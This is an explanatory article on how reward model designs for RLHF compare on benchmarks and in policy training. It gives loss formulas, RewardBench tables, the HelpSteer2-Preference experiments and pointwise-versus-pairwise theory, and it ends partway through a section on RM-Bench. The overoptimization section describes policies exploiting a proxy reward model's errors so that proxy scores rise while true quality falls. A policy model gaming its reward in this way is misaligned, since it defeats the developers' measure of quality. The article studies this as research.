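# How Reward Model Designs Compare on Benchmarks and in Reinforcement Learning

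## What reward models are and how they are compared

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that scores or compares the answers of another language model. Developers use its output to train that other model, called the policy. Reward models are useful because there is no formula for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a helpful tone or a good story. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, though, and a reward model learns from these judgments to evaluate answers that nobody has judged.

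The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Third, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more probable. The release of ChatGPT made this procedure famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

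Researchers compare reward models in two ways. The first, which takes less compute, is to test them on a benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs with the better answer in each pair labeled. The second is to train a policy with each reward model and compare the quality of the policies. The two methods often rank reward models differently, partly because of what each design outputs.

### The designs and their formulas

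The oldest design is the scalar reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The usual way to train it is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

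$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many labelled pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can only reveal differences between scores, since adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged.

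A regression reward model has the same architecture but learns to predict the absolute mark $s$ that raters give each answer, for instance 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Training minimises the squared error $(r(x,y) - s)^2$. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one version that predicts five such marks (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity) and another that predicts helpfulness alone. They also tested two ways of adding preference strength to the Bradley-Terry loss. If $m$ is the preference strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", the margin loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$ and the scaled loss is $-m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$.

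Generative reward models keep the language model's ability to write. The simplest kind, an answer-only judge, reads an instruction $c$, a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, labeled A and B, and outputs only the letter of the better one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid c, x, y_a, y_b)$, where $l$ is the correct letter and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token $w$ (a word or piece of a word). The probability of the token "A" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

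A thinking judge writes out its reasoning $z$ before the letter, so its verdict depends on that reasoning. Developers can train it to imitate human explanations, or let it write freely and reward it when the letter matches the label.

### One prompt, two answers

Liu, Shi and Sun use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on chatbot answers. A user asks who the South African president is. Answer A, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is "Jacob Zuma". Answer B, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user preferred B. The scores below are made up for illustration.

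Suppose a Bradley-Terry model scores response A 0.4 and response B 1.0. The gap of 0.6 means the model predicts a 65% chance that people prefer B. If a person does prefer B, the loss is 0.44, and a training step widens the gap. If the person marks B "much better", the scaled loss triples this to 1.31, while the margin loss is 2.49 because it subtracts 3 from the gap.

A regression model needs a rating for each answer, such as 1 for A and 4 for B, so it cannot learn from this label. If it predicts 2.5 for A and 3.1 for B, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.81, and training moves each prediction towards its own rating regardless of the other answer.

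An answer-only judge reads both answers together and might give the letter B a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. It does not score the Ramaphosa answer separately. It may also be biased towards the first or second position, so developers commonly train it on both orders.

The thinking judge might write that Zuma left office in 2018 and conclude that response B is better. If it learns from human explanations, it is trained to predict every word of the explanation. If it learns from verdicts, it writes perhaps eight judgments of the pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if it picks B and 0 otherwise. A judgment that picks B because B is longer therefore gets the same reward as one that picks B because of the 2018 date.

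These designs bundle together three choices:

| Design | Reads | Puts out | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | one answer | a number | preferences between two answers |
| Regression model | one answer | one or more numbers | absolute ratings |
| Answer-only judge | usually two answers | a letter, with a probability | preferences, as text to imitate |
| Thinking judge | usually two answers | reasoning, then a letter | written explanations, or reinforcement learning on verdicts |

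The design choices in the columns can vary independently. A generative model can read a single answer and write a score for it, and a scalar model can learn from ratings first and preferences afterwards, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried. But papers often change several of these choices at once. When a thinking judge beats a scalar model, the advantage may come from the reasoning or from seeing the two answers side by side. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) acknowledge that their own experiments do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because they trained answer-only judges by imitation and thinking judges by reinforcement learning.

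### What the uses require: an order, a gap or a winner

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no training of the policy. The policy writes N answers, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The outcome depends only on which answer scores highest, so rescaling the model's scores does not change it, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

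PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy itself, in many small steps. Left alone, this process drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, of which they keep a frozen copy, $\pi_{ref}$. Liu, Shi and Sun write the goal as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

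where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. PPO implementations usually charge the penalty token by token.

The size of the gap between scores matters here because the exact solution of this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then renormalises. With $\tau = 0.2$, the gap of 0.6 between the two presidents multiplies the odds of B over A by about 20. Doubling all the scores raises that factor to about 400, although the order of the answers and the accuracy on any benchmark stay the same. PPO also needs an extra network, about as large as the policy, that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer.

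GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, describes sampling a group of answers to the same prompt, scoring them all and converting each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others less probable. If six of the eight judgments above are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

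The division removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps their relative spacing. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third has an advantage of +0.45, so GRPO reinforces it. If the last score is 10 instead of 4, the order is the same, but the third answer's advantage is −0.28 and GRPO discourages it. Scores of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a reward model that scores the answers almost equally still produces a full-strength signal, much of which may be noise. If all the scores are identical, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the advantages are zero and there is no signal.

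PPO and GRPO both need a score for each answer, which a pairwise judge does not directly provide. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say these scores should preserve the order of preference, and the differences between them should reflect how much better one answer is than another. A later section covers experiments on how well comparisons convert into such scores.

Online DPO (direct preference optimization) avoids the conversion. At each step the policy writes two fresh answers, a judge names the winner $y^+$ and the loser $y^-$, and the policy minimises

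$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the policy's own change in probability replacing the score. The judge only picks a winner, so the formula treats narrow and large wins the same. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model as the judge and averaged its results over both orders of each pair to cancel position bias. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the policy trained this way to one trained by DPO on a fixed dataset in 64% of comparisons and preferred the DPO policy in 8%, with the rest ties. Fresh answers clearly helped, at least for these models, but they also mean that the judge must keep comparing text unlike anything in its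 training data.

### Benchmark accuracy

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A scalar model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if it scores the chosen one higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and random guessing gives 50%.

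The items fall into four categories. Chat (358 items) pairs good answers with plainly worse ones. Chat Hard (456) uses pairs that are closer in quality or contain traps, such as a polished answer to a slightly different question. Safety (740) mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a reward model that always favours refusal loses points. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with incorrect versions.

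The overall score averages the categories, so one Chat item weighs about four times as much as the average Reasoning item. The original leaderboard also included older test sets at half weight, which makes scores harder to compare across papers. ArmoRM, the highest-scoring open model that Lambert and colleagues list, scored 89.0 under that rule but would score 90.8 under the plain average of the four categories, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report for their models. By October 2024 the leading models scored about 94, which left little room to tell good models apart. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that leading models score 20 or more points lower on this successor benchmark.

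Benchmark accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks answers in the right order. It does not measure the size of the gaps between their scores, which affects training with PPO and GRPO. It also counts all mistakes equally, although Raychev and colleagues observe that in online DPO it matters where a judge's errors occur as well as how many there are. Finally, the test answers are fixed, while a policy in training generates new ones and increasingly favors those that the reward model overrates.

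### Overoptimization and the gold evaluator

Researchers call the result overoptimization. The reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Measuring it is expensive because people must judge a great many answers from a model that keeps changing. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, found a cheaper method that much of the later work has followed.

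*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced human labellers with a scalar reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study trained smaller proxy models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-N, and scored the answers with the gold model throughout. Because the gold model can easily score any number of answers, the proxy's error can be plotted as optimisation proceeds.

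The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point more optimisation makes the answers worse. The best-of-N formula was fixed using data up to N = 1,000 and still held when tested at N = 60,000.

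Selection is part of the mechanism. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise. Picking answers with high proxy scores then also favors noise, and if noise and quality have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it, so the authors concluded that something else also contributed, either less well-behaved noise or errors that appear only far from the training data.

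Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, though the authors warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also tested whether two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data. They described the evidence for this as weak. The test addressed an early form of the question of whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs.

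All of their models were scalar and descended from GPT-3, so the specific numbers are dated, but the method is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and Raychev and colleagues use a generative gold evaluator of 32 billion. A gold evaluator can also make errors of its own. The one that Raychev and colleagues trained agrees with the labels on 79% of held-out pairs from its source data. Those labels come from Reddit votes on human-written stories, and nobody has measured how often the evaluator agrees with people on the stories that a policy writes after hundreds of training steps.

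### What a matched comparison must hold equal

If one laboratory's thinking judge beats another's scalar model, the design is only one of many possible causes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues set three conditions for comparing Bradley-Terry and regression training fairly. Both models must learn from the same prompts and answers. Each must also have labels collected in the format it uses, because converting ratings into preferences loses information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Finally, the labels must be good enough for a difference to show. They cite earlier work in which Llama-3-70B models scored at most 60% on Chat Hard after training on several noisy datasets but over 80% after training on a cleaner one, a gain from data alone that is far larger than most design changes produce.

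The designs must also share the same base model and receive equal tuning effort, but their settings need not be identical. In the same study, the best learning rate varied threefold between designs, so using one value for all of them would have put some at a disadvantage.

Comparing reward models by the policies they train requires controlling more conditions. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list the learning algorithm, the data and its labelling, the quality of value estimation and the sampling procedure among the factors that obscure the effect of a reward design. The starting policy, the training prompts, the number of steps and the final evaluator also affect the comparison. Lineage, the family of checkpoints from which a model descends, matters too, because a policy can turn out markedly worse when its reward model comes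 from a different family.

Some of these conditions conflict. The same penalty coefficient in PPO constrains training differently when two reward models' scores have different spreads, so a fair test has to tune the coefficient separately for each model or put the scores on a common scale. The choice of algorithm can also affect the comparison. Online DPO can use a pairwise verdict directly, but GRPO needs a score for every answer, so a pairwise judge may do badly under GRPO because of how its verdicts were converted into scores.

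## Regression, Bradley-Terry and written comparisons trained on the same data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024), Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same data to train regression models, Bradley-Terry models and judges that write comparisons. They started from NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, which has ratings for two answers to each of about 10,000 real user prompts, and added human preferences between the answers, with written reasons. They knew of no other public dataset with separately collected ratings and preferences for the same answers. Comparing regression and Bradley-Terry training on equal terms requires both.

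### Two kinds of label for the same answers

Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on the five HelpSteer2 qualities, then chose the better answer and marked the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They also explained each choice, in about four sentences on average.

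Three to five people judged most pairs, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on direction and strength had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore kept the three closest judgments for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three judgments were more than two points apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation, with a kappa of 0.878. Part of this rise comes from the selection itself, since keeping the closest three of five judgments would raise agreement even among people who guessed.

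Preference strength correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so the preferences largely repeat the ratings. Any extra information in the preferences has to come from a minority of pairs, mainly those with equal ratings.

### What the losses do with preference strength

Let $\Delta$ be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores the preference strength $m$. The margin loss, which subtracts $m$ from the gap, keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well beyond $m$. The scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by $m$, has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. Wang and colleagues worked out the losses for several cases, including these:

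| Score gap $\Delta$ | Human label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 (right order) | much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 (wrong order) | slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 (wrong order) | much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They argue that the margin loss of 2.13 in the second row could push the model away from a prediction that was already right. This cannot happen for a single pair, because the margin loss always widens the gap in the right direction. A different weakness is that the slope of the margin loss, which determines how hard a pair pushes the scores apart, never exceeds 1. When the model has a pair badly wrong ($\Delta = -3$), the push is 0.98 for a "slightly better" label and 1.00 for "much better", so strength hardly matters when the model most needs correcting. Under the scaled loss,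 the push rises from 0.95 to 2.86 for the same two labels.

The scaled loss may also be less sensitive to labelling mistakes. Annotators are more likely to pick the wrong answer as better when two answers are close in quality, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight.

### The RewardBench scores

Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, and the researchers tried three learning rates for each design. The written judges are thinking judges trained by imitation. They learned to read both answers, write a human annotator's explanation and then give a verdict. One variant learned to give only the verdict. All the judges in the table below also trained on both orders of each pair.

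| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
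| Judge, written justification | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Judge, verdict label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Combined model | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry training matters little, as long as the training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preferences. They thought the judges did worse because comparing two answers is harder than scoring one.

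Regression (93.0) and scaled Bradley-Terry (92.7) score so closely on RewardBench that it is hard to tell whether they are tied or one is slightly better. With 2,985 items in four equally weighted categories, each overall score has a standard error of about half a point. On Chat Hard, the two models differ by about three items. The researchers also compared up to four checkpoints from each training run and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to rank them. For the regression model with five ratings, they also searched for the weighting of the ratings that scored best on RewardBench, but the model still scored below the helpfulness-only model.

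The 1.2-point gain from the plain to the scaled loss is more likely to be real. Data handling had an effect of similar size. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread judgments, the score of their best model before its final adjustment fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3.

### Why the combination scored highest

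The combined model began as the helpfulness-only regression model. Training it on preferences with the scaled loss raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. The last 0.4 points came from ExPO, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they moved during that training. The researchers chose an extrapolation factor of 1.52 after trying more than two dozen values, so some of that gain may be luck.

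Another experiment supports the idea that the preferences contain information the ratings lack. The researchers turned the old ratings into preference pairs, using the difference in helpfulness, and repeated the second stage of training on them. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model alone. Reversing the order of the stages did not help either. A regression model that started from the Bradley-Terry model scored 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry scores range from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4.

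There is also a mathematical reason why learning to predict ratings should help with ranking. Suppose a model's errors on two answers are $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$. The error in the gap between them is $\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B$, and its square is at most $2\epsilon_A^2 + 2\epsilon_B^2$. Smaller squared errors on single answers therefore limit how often the model can get a pair in the wrong order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for models that learn from ratings and preferences. The converse does not hold, since a model that predicts every rating 10 points too high has large squared errors but still ranks every pair correctly. NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

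### The written judges

The written explanations hurt mainly on Reasoning, where the judge scored 84.9 with explanations and 90.9 with verdicts alone. On Chat Hard they helped slightly, with 82.2 against 80.0. The annotators were explaining preferences between general chat answers, and such explanations may teach little about finding a bug in code. The explanations were also free-form, and only about half contained the word "because". Training on up to three explanations per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, so still more text might have helped further.

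Wang and colleagues support their claim that comparison is a harder task by noting that GPT-4o and the untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score only 86.7 and 84.0 as judges. But in the same results table, two judges that other companies built on Llama-3.1-70B score 92.7 (Salesforce's SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge) and 93.3 (Skywork-Critic). Their training data differed, so these are not matched comparisons, but they show that a judge of this size can match a scalar model on RewardBench. The verdict-only judge's 3-point deficit may therefore come more from training by imitation on 6,766 pairs than from a weakness of judges in general.

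### The policies in the appendix

Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning because these had the highest accuracy. They did not test this by training separate policies with their regression and Bradley-Terry models. Only two policies in the main experiment learned from a reward model, and both used the combined model. Three others learned directly from the preferences by DPO.

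An appendix reports one policy trained with a different reward model and tested on Arena Hard, a set of 500 demanding user prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The starting policy won 55.7% of the time. PPO with the combined model raised its win rate to 58.6%, while PPO with an older NVIDIA regression model lowered it to 49.3%.

Too much else differed to treat this as evidence against regression. The older regression model is based on Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, was not trained on the preferences, and scores 88.8 on RewardBench, 5.3 points below the combined model. The policy trained with the combined model also had two rounds of PPO, while the other policy had one.

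The learning algorithm made a much larger difference. The researchers kept the same combined reward model but replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. Their version samples four answers per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. The resulting policy won 85.0% of the time on Arena Hard, 26 points more than the PPO policy. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a reward model's design or be mistaken for it.

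The appendix also tests the labels more cleanly, without a reward model. The researchers trained two policies directly with DPO, one on the human preferences and the other on pairs derived from the ratings. The policy trained on human preferences had a win rate of 52.8% on Arena Hard, compared with 47.7% for the other, so the human preferences were better training data. Neither policy matched the model it started from on this test.

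### Chat Hard and the GPT-4 labels

The combined model had the highest overall score on the RewardBench leaderboard, but it did much worse on Chat Hard than its closest rival, scoring 85.7 against 91.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Wang and colleagues broke down the Chat Hard results by who had decided which answer was better.

| Chat Hard subset | Labelled by | Combined model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
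| LLMBar manual | humans | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar neighbor | humans | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar natural | humans | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The two models score within 2.2 points of each other on the human-labelled subsets, but 10.8 to 19.2 points apart on the GPT-4-labelled subsets. The Skywork model gets 26 more of the 456 items right, and 23 of those 26 come from the 176 items with GPT-4 labels. Those 23 items add about 1.3 points to its overall RewardBench score, four times the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry training.

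Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model learned GPT-4's preferences because its training data included OffsetBias, a dataset with GPT-4 judgments. If so, a high score on these subsets partly measures agreement with GPT-4. However, they did not test this by retraining the model without OffsetBias. The model may instead have scored well because it had trained on similar examples, since OffsetBias was designed to teach judges to resist attractive but wrong answers, and the adversarial subsets of LLMBar contain such answers.

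A small check in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the labels are mostly sound. The researchers took 50 of the RewardBench items that their ten best models most often got wrong and asked senior PhD students in language processing to judge them. The majority verdict matched the benchmark's label on 98% of the items. However, the sample came from the whole benchmark and may have included few of the items with GPT-4 labels.

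### Forty base models and a much larger gap

Ahrabian and colleagues mainly studied how the choice of base model affects a reward model, but in an appendix they compared regression with Bradley-Terry training. They trained 40 chat models, from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, once with regression on HelpSteer2 and once with Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression gave the higher RewardBench score for 37 of the 40, and the average advantage was 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 83.2 with regression and 68.7 with Bradley-Terry.

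This gap is far larger than the one Wang and colleagues found, but the recipes differ. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with regression on all five ratings, and their 40-model experiment did not include the scaled loss or the combination of both methods. In Wang and colleagues' 70B experiment, the same two designs scored 91.5 and 92.4, so regression did better in both studies.

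The regression models also received more training. With batches of 64, one pass over 6,766 pairs gives a Bradley-Terry model about 106 updates, while two passes over some 20,000 rated answers give a regression model about 625. The highest learning rate tried for regression was nearly twice the highest tried for Bradley-Terry. The regression models also used some of the preference data, because the researchers chose the weights of the five ratings using the 352 validation pairs.

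Some Bradley-Terry scores are so low that training must have failed. Falcon3-7B scored 50.6 on Chat, the easiest category, where guessing gives 50. It scored 96.6 after regression training. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training than with regression. They conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model and is the better choice where ratings are available.

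They also suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger models, which would reconcile their result with the tie at 70B. In their tables, however, the gap is generally larger for bigger models. It averages about 5 points for the nine models under 2 billion parameters and about 16 for the 21 models of 6 billion or more, and it is largest, at 28 points, for the biggest model, Falcon3-10B. More likely, a short run of plain Bradley-Terry training on a small dataset is unreliable, and the 70B model tolerated it. The experiment shows that regression was easier to train on this data, but not how a well-tuned Bradley-Terry model of 8 billion parameters would compare.

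The choice of base model mattered as much as the choice of loss. The same regression recipe gave scores from 72.2 to 88.1 across the 21 larger models.

### Classifying each answer separately

Regression needs ratings, which are not always available. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested another alternative to Bradley-Terry that needs only preferences. They split every pair, label the preferred answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier on the single answers. The classifier's raw output, before its conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. For a pair with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ the loss is

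$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r_l)\big)$$

For the two answers about the South African president, with scores of 1.0 and 0.4, the classification loss is 1.23 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44. The Bradley-Terry loss is $\log(1+e^{r_l-r_w})$, and the classification loss is $\log\big[(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})\big]$. The product inside the second logarithm expands to $1+e^{r_l-r_w}$ plus two positive terms, so the classification loss is never smaller than the Bradley-Terry loss. Reducing the classification loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on the Bradley-Terry loss.

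The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, while the classification loss also depends on their level. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but makes the classification loss much worse. A classifier learns, in effect, how likely an answer is to win against a typical opponent. This is a drawback when both answers are excellent, because the classifier is still trained to treat one of them as a losing answer.

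Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six base models, two with 2 billion parameters and four with 7 or 8 billion. To limit computation, they did not train the language models. They stored each model's internal representation of the answers and trained a small neural network on it or, for the classifier only, a set of decision trees. The preferences came from a gold evaluator, with errors added deliberately and more often when two answers were close in quality. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and scored its picks with the gold evaluator.

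Classification generally gave better picks than Bradley-Terry, and its advantage held at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. It also lost less quality as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out most disputed pairs, which should bring its share of wrong labels closer to the range where Bradley-Terry does well.

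Best-of-N only needs a reward model to put answers in the right order, but in PPO and GRPO the gaps between scores also affect the policy. Sun and colleagues argue that the right order is all a reward model needs, and they tested only best-of-N, so their result does not show that a classifier would train a better policy with PPO or GRPO.

They also found that preferences between answers to different prompts made better training data than preferences between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were similar. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. Such comparisons would be harder for a person than for a gold evaluator, which already has a score for every answer. Scores for different prompts also may not be on the same scale.

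### When comparing answers helps

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, treat that question mathematically. They assume that developers already have a numerical rating for every answer and must choose how to use it. Pointwise training fits each rating, as a regression reward model does. Pairwise training fits the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Their model of the true reward has two parts:

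$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

Here $f^*$ is what the reward model can learn about the answer, and $b^*$ is a shift that depends only on the prompt. For instance, raters may give higher marks to every answer to an easy question. The shift does not affect which answer is best, and subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels it.

For pairwise training to help, the ratings must contain shifts that depend only on the prompt and that the reward model cannot represent. Answers to the same prompt must also differ often enough in the features that determine quality.

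An invented example shows how rating shifts between prompts can mislead a pointwise model. Suppose that citing a source makes an answer one mark better, and that raters give three extra marks to every answer to an easy prompt. The easy prompt has three answers without a source, rated 3, and one with a source, rated 4. The hard prompt has one answer without a source, rated 0, and three with a source, rated 1. The average rating is 2.25 without a source and 1.75 with one, so a simple pointwise model that uses only the presence of a source learns that citing one makes an answer half a mark worse. Within each prompt, however, the answers with a source are always rated one mark higher, and a pairwise model learns that difference.

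Without the shifts, the pointwise model does better when the two answers to a prompt nearly always match in whether they have a source. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 49 have two answers with a source, 49 have two without, and 2 have one of each. Each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The pointwise model compares 100 answers with a source against 100 without, so it estimates the one-mark benefit with a standard error of about 0.14. The pairwise model can learn from only the two prompts whose answers differ, so its standard error is 1.0, as large as the benefit itself. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it gets the direction wrong about 16% of the time.

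Lee and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. For simple linear models, the error bound for pointwise training includes a term for the unmodelled shifts, and more data does not remove this term. The bound for pairwise training has no such term, but part of it can grow without limit as informative pairs become rarer. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers to each, pointwise training did better when there were no shifts, but pairwise training overtook it as the shifts grew.

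They also ran an experiment on language-model answers, with a linear scorer on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. The experiment measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the answer the scorer ranked highest instead of the best one. With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, pairwise training gave significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. At 512 answers, the reduction was 9.7%, 13.0% or 24.0%, depending on the source.

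HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, far below the range where that advantage was clear. A 70-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt can also learn the shifts itself, which a linear scorer on frozen representations may not be able to do. Both would help explain why regression and Bradley-Terry training performed about equally well at that size. The theory applies only loosely here, because it covers squared errors on rating differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

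## Subtle errors and misleading style: scalar and generative models on hard benchmarks

NVIDIA's combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, but on the hardest level of the newer RM-Bench it got only 48.0% of comparisons right, slightly worse than guessing. RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model still prefers a correct answer when a flawed one looks more polished. JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones in difficult subjects. Thinking judges often beat scalar models on both benchmarks, but they usually also differ in base model and training data.

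### How the two benchmarks work

RM-Bench builds each chat item from a correct GPT-4o answer by inserting a targeted error, sometimes by changing a single word. People then check that the first version is right and the second wrong. Both versions come from the same model, which removes a stylistic clue present in RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that many correct mathematics answers in RewardBench put the result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading.

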